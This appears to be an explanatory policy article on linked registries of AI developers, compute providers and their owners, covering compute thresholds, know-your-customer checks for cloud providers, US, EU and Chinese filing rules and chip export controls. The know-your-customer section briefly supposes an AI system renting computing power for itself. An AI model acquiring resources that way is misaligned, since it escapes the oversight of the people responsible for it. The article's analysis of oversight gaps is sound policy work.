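# Registries linking AI developers, compute providers and their owners

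## What would a registry of AI developers, compute providers and owners record?

A registry is an official set of records that named parties must file and keep up to date. Governments keep registries of companies, aircraft, medicines and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A registry for advanced artificial intelligence would cover the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the companies that sell or rent them computing power, and the people who own and control these companies. To be of much use, it would have to be a linked registry, a set of registries joined so that an official can follow the same company, person, data centre or model from one to another.

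The full linked registry is still a proposal, though some of its parts already exist. Company registers are old and common. Registers of the people who own or control companies are newer and less complete. A few laws now require AI developers to file some information, while registries of individual AI chips exist mostly as proposals in policy papers.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) objects that policymakers' knowledge of generative AI depended entirely on what companies chose to disclose. It proposes that developers of the largest models confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office, and that the law ban the use of unregistered models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a detailed design. It points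 to ordinary company registration, which requires a company to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, because lawsuits and public enforcement actions begin with those papers. The simplest use of a registry is to give officials a name and an address, which requires no technical insight into AI.

### Why oversight settled on computing power

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of text, images or other data. The computing power this takes is called "compute", and the size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or group of chips in operations per second.) A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legal threshold, which lawmakers usually set in FLOP.

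More compute has fairly predictably meant more capable models, which alone gives officials a reason to care about it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds practical reasons. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold chips more easily than algorithms or data files, which are easy to copy. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

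The chips also come from few companies. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts one firm's share of these chips, called AI accelerators, at about 86 percent. It puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic-chip manufacturing at 92 percent, though that figure comes from a 2021 source. High prices also limit the number of buyers. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. An overseer tracking large quantities of chips therefore has few parties to monitor.

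A registry that starts from compute would catch the big training runs but miss a good deal else. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous even though they took little compute to train, and that running a copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability.

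### People, companies, data centres and models

Such a registry would have to describe four kinds of thing.

A registry would naturally start with companies, since they buy and rent compute and train models. Banking offers a useful list of what to record about them. Its know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a bank to establish who a customer is, and often who owns it, before serving it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar checks for compute. Each customer's file would contain the company's name, proof of legal existence, legal form, registered office, directors and senior managers, and an identifying number such as a tax number.

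A company's owner is often another company, which has an owner of its own. The company at the top of such a chain is the ultimate parent. Some companies in the chain may be shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. A shell can have an innocent purpose, such as holding property or shares, but it can also hide an owner.

A registry needs to record people because every chain of companies ends in human beings. The legal owner of a company is the person or company named as holding its shares. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The two differ when the named holder is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship on behalf of another person. Egan and Heim cite the definition in a US Treasury rule, under which a beneficial owner is any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25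 percent of it. A person with no shares can therefore qualify. They propose that the compute provider record each beneficial owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, which together distinguish people who share a name.

The basic entry for a data centre would give its location, owner and operator, and the number and type of its chips. Some proposals would also register individual chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers register every high-performance chip at the factory, in a database that records its serial number, ownership history, declared uses and transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer. Sastry and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could secretly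 manufacture untracked chips near the state of the art, because the factories are so hard to build. They are less sure how to mark each chip cheaply without damaging it.

Finally, the registry would record models and the training runs that produced them. McKernon and colleagues propose an entry with basic information on the developer, the model's size, the compute used to train it, the amount and origin of the data, general information about the hardware, and the results of any safety tests. Developers would file the entry before releasing the model and confirm or correct it twice a year. A linked registry would need more than general information about hardware, because an official could not use that to identify a particular data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a record that would provide that link. Data centre operators would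 note which model or project each large job belonged to, whether the job was training or everyday use, and how big it was. The paper rates the guarantee as weak, since a determined cheat could split one job so that it looked like several.

Five types of link connect these entries. A person or company *owns* a company or a data centre. A person or company *controls* another company, perhaps through voting rights or a power to appoint directors, and can do so without owning most of it. A chipmaker or reseller *sells to* a buyer. A compute provider, meaning a company that sells access to large amounts of computing power, *rents to* a developer. A developer *trains* a model. Every link needs a start date and an end date, because owners sell shares and rental contracts expire.

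One company can also be both an AI developer and a compute provider. SpaceX trains its own models and has begun renting capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Other developers use only their parent company's data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) would count such in-house suppliers as compute providers, so that a firm could not escape the rules by calling its use internal.

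A simple list of chip owners would not show how much computing power AI developers rent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI accelerator) and Anthropic 1.2 million.

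These are outsiders' estimates, pieced together from company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports, and their margins of error are wide. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million because Epoch AI is unsure how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. Epoch AI's ownership figures also don't follow a strict legal or financial definition of an owner. The figures are good enough for studying an industry, but an official who wants to fine someone needs a filing.

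### Three questions that no single record answers

The case for linking the records, as opposed to merely keeping them, rests on three questions:

1. Who is behind this chip purchase?
2. Does one developer's use of compute, added up across several providers, pass a legal threshold?
3. Who can direct this developer?

An invented example shows why each of them is awkward. Quillon Labs, a developer, trains a model in two stages. It rents 35,000 H100 chips for 90 days from a cloud provider called Harrow, then moves the half-trained model to another provider, Fennel, where it rents 30,000 chips for another 90 days. Osier, a holding company (one that exists mainly to own shares in others), owns most of Quillon's shares and all of Fennel's. On paper Osier belongs to a lawyer, who is a nominee for an investor, Vera Lind.

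Take the threshold first. A provider can estimate a customer's compute from its own bills:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP/s × seconds of use × share of top speed achieved

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes around 60,000 H100 chips 90 days, if the chips average 34 percent of their top speed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used 10²⁶ FLOP as its reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At the same average speed, Quillon used about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Harrow and 5.0 × 10²⁵ at Fennel. Each provider sees a customer at little more than half the threshold, although Quillon's total of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP is just over it.

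Neither provider can calculate that sum alone, and US competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other about their customers, as Egan and Heim note. The sum is also only an upper bound on the size of the training run, because some of the rented time may have gone to failed experiments or to serving users. Egan and Heim suggest that a project's total use could be two to four times what the training took. An official can therefore use the bills as grounds to ask Quillon about the run, then check Quillon's training record, which the company has some reason to understate, against the bills.

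Fennel bought its 30,000 chips from a reseller, whose file correctly names Fennel as the buyer. Tracing the purchase to Lind requires an ownership record connecting Fennel to Osier and an honest entry about the nominee connecting Osier to Lind. Fennel's rental records then show that the chips were used for Quillon, a company under the same owner. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They want more outside scrutiny in such cases, but the reseller's file alone would give no reason to apply it here.

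The company register lists Quillon's directors but not Lind, who may well give them instructions.

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains in this case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Government | The four companies and their directors | The person behind Osier |
| Beneficial-owner record | Government | Vera Lind, if the lawyer's role is disclosed | Chips, rentals and models |
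| Chip sale file | Reseller | 30,000 chips sold to Fennel | Who uses the chips |
| Customer and billing file | Harrow | Quillon: 35,000 chips for 90 days | Quillon's use of Fennel |
| Customer and billing file | Fennel | Quillon: 30,000 chips for 90 days | Quillon's use of Harrow |
| Model and training record | Quillon | The model and its declared training compute | An independent check on the total |

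Before combining the rows, the official has to decide which records in different databases refer to the same person or company. This is called record linkage. Names alone can make it difficult, since Harrow may have billed "Quillon Labs Ltd" while Fennel billed "Quillon Laboratories". Record linkage can go wrong in two ways. A false match joins two records of different parties, so Quillon might have to answer for a stranger's computing. A missed match leaves two records of the same party separate, so here each half of the training run would stay below the threshold. If Harrow and Fennel had both recorded Quillon's tax number, the official could compare the numbers instead of guessing from the names.

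## Which AI developers, models and data centres must be registered?

By December 2026 the United States, the European Union and China had all required some companies to file information about advanced AI. American state laws base the requirement on the developer, the EU's AI Act on the model, and China's rules on services offered to the public. A separate EU law covers data centres because of the electricity they use. The two main proposals for a model registry are older than most of these filings, and enforcement under both would involve the developers' customers.

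### Barring the use of unregistered models

Hadfield and colleagues wanted the registry to start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote in 2023. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. Developers would describe their models to that office without handing over the models or the training data. A developer that filed a deceptive description would face substantial penalties, and at the least would lose its registration.

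Nobody could legally offer or use an unregistered model, including one that had lost its registration. A bank building a customer-service tool on a model would therefore ask the developer for proof of registration, to avoid breaking the law itself. Customers would do much of the checking, and a developer that refused to register would have nobody to sell to. McKernon and colleagues also rely mainly on this ban for enforcement, but they add fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover, so that the fines would be significant even for a large company.

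Their form is longer than the 2023 one. Besides the basic facts about the developer, the model and its training, it would cover whether the model is open source, an outline of its architecture, its security, what it does, and how the developer monitors it after release. To limit the burden, registration would not be a licence and would impose no safety standard. A developer could also group related models into a family and keep full entries only for the most capable ones.

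A ban on use works only if a model has outside users who might ask for proof of registration, so it doesn't reach a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, argues that a model used only inside a company can become dangerously capable before the public has access to any model like it. If registration were required only at release, the registry might not list such a model until after it had become dangerous.

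Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to separate careful developers from troubling ones. Most of those who comply will mean no harm, they argue, so anyone who avoids registering deserves a closer look. That is reasonable, but officials can't use the registry alone to find developers who never filed. They would also need another record, such as chip sales, or the power to inspect. McKernon and colleagues describe a registry with that power, the US programme for laboratories handling dangerous germs and toxins, whose officials inspect laboratories to confirm their filings and run background checks on key staff.

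### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

For a little over a year, the United States came close to collecting both developers' and data centres' records. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, had to file the first kind of report. It covered their training plans, security measures, safety test results, and who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to file the second kind, giving the cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted if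 its machines were in one data centre, had fast network connections between them, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

A cluster needed around 100,000 H100 chips to reach the threshold, since each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. In the invented case of Quillon Labs, the developer would have had to report its run of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its two providers, with 35,000 and 30,000 chips, would each have stayed well below the cluster threshold and filed nothing. The order also did not expressly require a developer to say where it had trained its model, so even complete sets of model and cluster reports might have been impossible to match. The owner of the weights is usually the developer itself, so identifying that owner would not usually reveal who owns the developer.

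The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### California and New York

States then moved first. ARI counts three that have enacted laws on safety at frontier developers, California and New York among them.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year, describes two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies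 that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties under SB 53, none of which requires developers to disclose who owns them. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, notify the state of serious safety incidents, set up an internal channel for whistleblowers and tell staff about their rights.

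New York's law does require one. The state legislature passed the first version in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. Among other changes, they defined large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The thresholds in the amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, now match California's. Universities doing academic research are exempt, and so is Empire AI, a research consortium.

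The ownership rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the statute that contains it, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the statement, which must give:

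- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, past and present, above certain percentages;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The rule covers developing and operating a model as well as releasing it, so a developer must file a statement even if it never sells access. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

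If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If either trades on a stock exchange, the statement need list only those who own at least 50 percent. A wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company seems to fit both descriptions, because the subsidiary is privately held and its parent is listed, so the state office will have to choose which rule to apply.

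New York's 5 percent threshold is stricter than the 25 percent in the US Treasury rule that Egan and Heim cite, but its clause lacks that rule's alternative test of substantial control. The Act's list of definitions also does not explain "beneficially own". A founder with 3 percent of a private company's shares but most of its votes might not have to be listed, depending on whether the office counts votes as part of an "interest" in the company.

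Suppose Quillon earns $300 million a year and Fennel, a cloud provider with the same owner, earns $250 million. Quillon is then a large frontier developer, because its affiliates' revenue is counted with its own. But Quillon does not have to name Fennel in its disclosure statement, even though an official would need to know that the two are connected to check whether Quillon should have filed.

New York requires a developer's report on a new model to include details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report need not name the data centre or the chip supplier, or give the number of operations used in training, although that number determines whether the law applies. California's legislature seems to have recognised this problem. It told the Department of Technology to consider in its annual review, first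 due by 1 January 2027, whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model or company falls under the state's law.

New York's office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The statute is unclear on whether the list will include the developers' owners. The clause exempting incident reports and risk assessments from the state's freedom-of-information law doesn't mention the disclosure statement, so a journalist might be able to request one.

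In New York, the penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, and the office can add fees and costs. Over a year the penalty alone comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. A developer with something to hide about its owners might choose to pay. A fine tied to turnover, as McKernon and colleagues propose, would be much harder to ignore.

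### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, follows New York's ownership wording almost exactly, including the 5 and 50 percent thresholds and the five-year look back. The legislative tracking service LegiScan lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for the committee to take it up in September. AI legislation has generally moved slowly. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

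Under the bill, a large developer would file a statement with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and renew it every year. A company without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

The bill differs more in whom it covers. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but defines a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Counting spending makes sense because an AI company can train very large models long before it earns much from them. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and billions in spending would be exempt from the extra duties in California and New York but subject to them under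 the federal bill. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt. ARI's blueprint would cover that laboratory because it has no revenue requirement, only thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year.

Two details of the drafting could narrow the bill's reach. First, the federal definition of an affiliate refers only to control through an intermediary, while New York's covers control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal definition would leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, so the subsidiary's revenue and spending would not count. This is probably a slip, and the committee could fix it with a few words. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which looks deliberate. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may one day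 fall below the compute threshold of 10²⁶, and Congress would then have to pass another law to lower it. ARI would instead let the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

The bill would also require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months to hire licensed verification organisations, which would have access to their records, staff and systems. These organisations would assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. They would probably see its compute contracts, but their reports would not have to name suppliers or owners.

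### Filings in Europe and China

Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential registry with a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have put details of large models in a public database. Under Article 52 of the final Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test for "systemic risk" or the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the test. The Commission publishes a list of the models but keeps notifications that contain business secrets confidential.

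The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models and applies earlier. At the pace of its first rental, Quillon would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 days. If it meant to offer the model in Europe, it could not wait that long, because a company that has booked 35,000 chips for 90 days already knows its total will pass the threshold.

The provider must also keep technical documents and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. These documents state the model's size, the compute used and the training time, so they are more useful for checking whether a model meets a threshold than anything the American state laws require. But the Act does not require the provider to name its shareholders, its affiliates or the cloud company that supplied the compute. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, whom officials can contact. A provider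 that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

China requires companies to register algorithmic services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022, a company must file within ten working days of launching such a service, giving the provider's name, the kind of service and algorithm, and its own safety assessment. Rules from 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services that could have the same effects. There is no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot may need a filing while a much larger model used only inside a company does not.

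The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of filed algorithms and models and the companies behind them. Each filing receives a number, which the provider must display to users. Customers can look for this number before using a service, which makes it close to the proof of registration that Hadfield and colleagues had in mind. The rules do not require providers to name their owners or compute suppliers.

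### Data centres

The best-developed register of data centres in any of these places exists to save energy. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers every data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, except those used only for defence or civil protection. The owner or operator of each centre must report its name, owner, operators, municipality, opening date, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use every year. A European database holds the reports.

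Eight H100 chips in a standard server draw about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would run roughly 400 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 in the revoked American order. The database is therefore likely to include any European site large enough to train a frontier model, along with many that store hospital files or process card payments. The form has no field for the number or type of AI chips, or for customers, so an official could not tell these sites apart from the form alone, although high installed power would narrow the search considerably. Access is a larger obstacle, because the database's rules keep individual entries confidential and give the public only totals for each country and for the EU.

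### What an official could join

The table compares the filings. The last column describes the information an official could use to match a filing to a company register.

| Filing | Who must file | Who can see it | Owners, affiliates and compute suppliers | Details for matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; holders of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Federal government | Owner of the model's weights; clusters reported separately | No identifier specified |
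| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Public for plans and model reports; state for incidents and risk summaries | None | Developer's name |
| New York, RAISE Act disclosure (from January 2027) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | State office; public list of filers | Owners of 5 percent, or 50 percent if listed; no affiliates or suppliers | All business names, addresses, owners' names |
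| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over 36 months | Commerce Department; public list of filers | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act notification (in force) | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission; public list of models | None | No identifier specified |
| China's algorithm and generative-AI filings (in force) | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Regulator; public lists | None | Company name and filing number |
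| EU data-centre database (in force) | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Authorities; public totals only | Data centre's owner and operators; no customers | Names and municipality |

None of the legal texts expressly requires a company registration number, a tax number or any other identifier that a company register would also hold. China's filing number is the closest, but it is assigned to an algorithm or model, so a company with five products can have five numbers. Chinese government bodies use a single code to identify each company, but the regulator's public lists omit it.

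New York's disclosure statement would be the most useful for linking records. Developers must list every business name they use, which would help an official connect the two versions of Quillon's name in its providers' bills. The statement would help less with identifying owners, because the statute does not require their addresses or dates of birth. A statement could name Vera Lind as an owner without showing which person of that name she is. The state office could require more information without a new law, because the statute says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Adding a company number for the developer and each corporate owner would be a small change to the form. The federal bill lets the Under Secretary decide the form and manner of the statement but gives no similarly open-ended power over its contents.

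Even with a company number, New York's statement would identify only a developer's owners, not the other companies they own or the chips those companies have. If Quillon filed honestly, an official would learn that Osier owns most of it, but would have to find out elsewhere that Osier also owns Fennel, and that Fennel has 30,000 H100s. The sellers of those chips, and the cloud companies that rent them out, may have that information in their customer files.

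## What must sellers of chips and computing power know about their customers?

A chip seller's records show who paid for the chips and a cloud company's records show which account used them, but neither necessarily shows who owns the customer. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US law did not require cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. The United States has since proposed one set of checks for cloud companies and brought another into force through its export controls. Those controls, which it extended on 19 November 2026, may require a government licence for a sale because of where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters or who will rent the chips.

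### Checks on customers who rent compute

Under Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, providers would check only customers who use enough compute to develop a frontier model. The government would set this threshold as a total number of operations, which providers can estimate from customers' bills, and would review it regularly as training methods improve.

The provider would then establish who the customer is, using company and ownership details like those a bank keeps on its customers, and look for signs of fraud. Egan and Heim also want the check to confirm that the customer is a genuine legal entity, partly so that an AI system could not rent computing power for itself. The provider would keep records of its large customers. If a customer matched a profile the government had marked as high-risk, the provider would report that customer, and the government could order the provider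 to refuse service.

This power to refuse is the main reason to regulate rentals as well as sales. A provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip after export. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected that under a ban, American providers would lose business while China built up its own supply. A provider that kept its Chinese customers, they argued, would still see how much compute each one used.

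A threshold based on a total number of operations is awkward to apply when a customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time, because the provider learns only gradually that the customer is nearing it. Egan and Heim also recognised that a customer could split its work among providers, and they asked providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to prevent this.

Under the scheme, providers would report high-risk customers to officials and keep other customers' files themselves. That protects privacy, but it limits which customers' files officials could link. Quillon Labs, the invented developer, might look like an ordinary start-up to both of its providers, and then officials would receive neither file.

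Providers can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most providers already have enough information to estimate what type of job is running and how much compute it has used. The pattern of activity indicates the type of job. A large training run usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while activity on a service that answers users' questions rises and falls as people log on and off.

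A customer could disguise a training run by making its activity less regular, though this would slow the run somewhat. The pattern of activity also reveals little about the training data. For example, a provider with only bills and network traffic could not have applied the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order. It would have had to ask the customer or look at the data. Even accurate measurements of the work also don't identify the customer's owner.

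### The cloud rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made several of these ideas law. It would have applied to US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and, through them, to foreign resellers of their services. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin described the details in a review of the proposal.

A provider would have had to identify each customer and the customer's beneficial owners, defined under the Treasury rule as people with substantial control or a 25 percent stake. It could have skipped these checks only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. In practice, using this exemption would still have required an ownership check, since a provider can't tell whether all the owners are US persons until it knows who they are.

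The customer file would have included the company's name, place of incorporation, main business address and payment details, and the internet addresses, dates and times of the customer's logins. The payment and login records could help link related companies. Two companies with different names and directors may still pay from one bank account or log in from one office, which a company register would not show.

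The provider would have had to refuse an account if it could not verify the customer or the customer's owners. Customers would have had to report changes of ownership under their contracts, and the provider would have kept records of its checks for two years. A US provider would also have been responsible for its foreign resellers. If a reseller broke the rules and failed to fix the problem within 30 days, the provider would have had to stop supplying it.

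The Commerce Department would have received a description of each provider's checks, a yearly certificate of compliance, and a notice when a foreign customer trained a model that could be used in cyberattacks. It would not have routinely received the customer files. The demands on providers were still heavy. The department believed that many providers and resellers already collected the required information, but Gilbert + Tobin thought this might be "a pious hope".

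The firm expected the rule to take effect later in 2024, but the department had not finished it when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025. The notices about AI training came from that order. The revocation did not remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which came from an order Trump signed in January 2021. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so the 25 percent test would still be a proposal that does not bind cloud companies.

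### Why a company could rent chips that it could not buy

US export controls have covered the sale of AI chips for longer than they have covered rentals. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The export regulations list the embargoed countries as Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located, as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A seller therefore needs a licence to export these chips to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese group, just as it would to export them to the parent.

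The agency, usually known as BIS, published that guidance because companies had become unsure whether the requirement still applied. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate beneficial owners to find such parents. A separate rule, which would extend US blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed parties, was suspended until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

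BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a thousand advanced chips for a site in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre, and many did. Chinese firms dominate the market for rented AI chips in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

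BIS had begun to require customer checks for some chip exports before it closed this gap. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires recipients of certain exports to China to screen their users through "rigorous" KYC procedures, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The rule did not cover data centres outside China that rented to Chinese companies.

### The remote-access rule

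The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the licence requirement to those data centres. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

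The table shows how the older control on sales and the new controls fit together. "Listed place" means Macau or a Group D:5 country.

| Transaction | When it needs a licence | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a company anywhere | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed place | Who is at the top of the buyer's ownership chain |
| Selling advanced chips for a data centre anywhere | The seller knows the data centre will give more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed place | Who the data centre's customers are, and their ultimate parents |
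| Starting to serve such customers with chips already in a data centre | The service exceeds the same threshold | Who uses the chips now, and whether a customer's parent has changed |
| Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Always, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the sender files reports | Where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters |

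The requirement in the second row is the most demanding for a chip seller, who must check the buyer's customers as well as the buyer. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that then rents to a Chinese developer. Identifying the data centre can also be complicated. In its guidance on the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may provide the security or use the compute. A seller that checks only the building's owner may therefore miss the companies that own or use the chips.

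The duty continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre may need a licence when it changes from permitted work to serving the restricted customers above the threshold, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original export. A provider therefore needs to keep its customers' ownership details up to date. If a Chinese group buys a Canadian customer halfway through a rental, the customer's name and address may stay the same while its ultimate parent changes.

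Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". For foreign data centres that US courts cannot easily reach, the risk of losing their next delivery of chips may be a stronger reason to comply than the risk of legal action. Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects for these customers contestable.

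BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the service outright. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. To rely on that exemption, a provider has to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is. Work by Heim and colleagues suggests that a provider could often distinguish training from everyday use, but to tell a recommender from a chatbot, it may need the customer to describe its software.

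The rule's licence requirement for the five added countries depends on the destination. BIS considers the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved user) higher than normal there, and US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Japanese-owned data centre in Malaysia needs a licence for new chips, but an American-owned one there does not.

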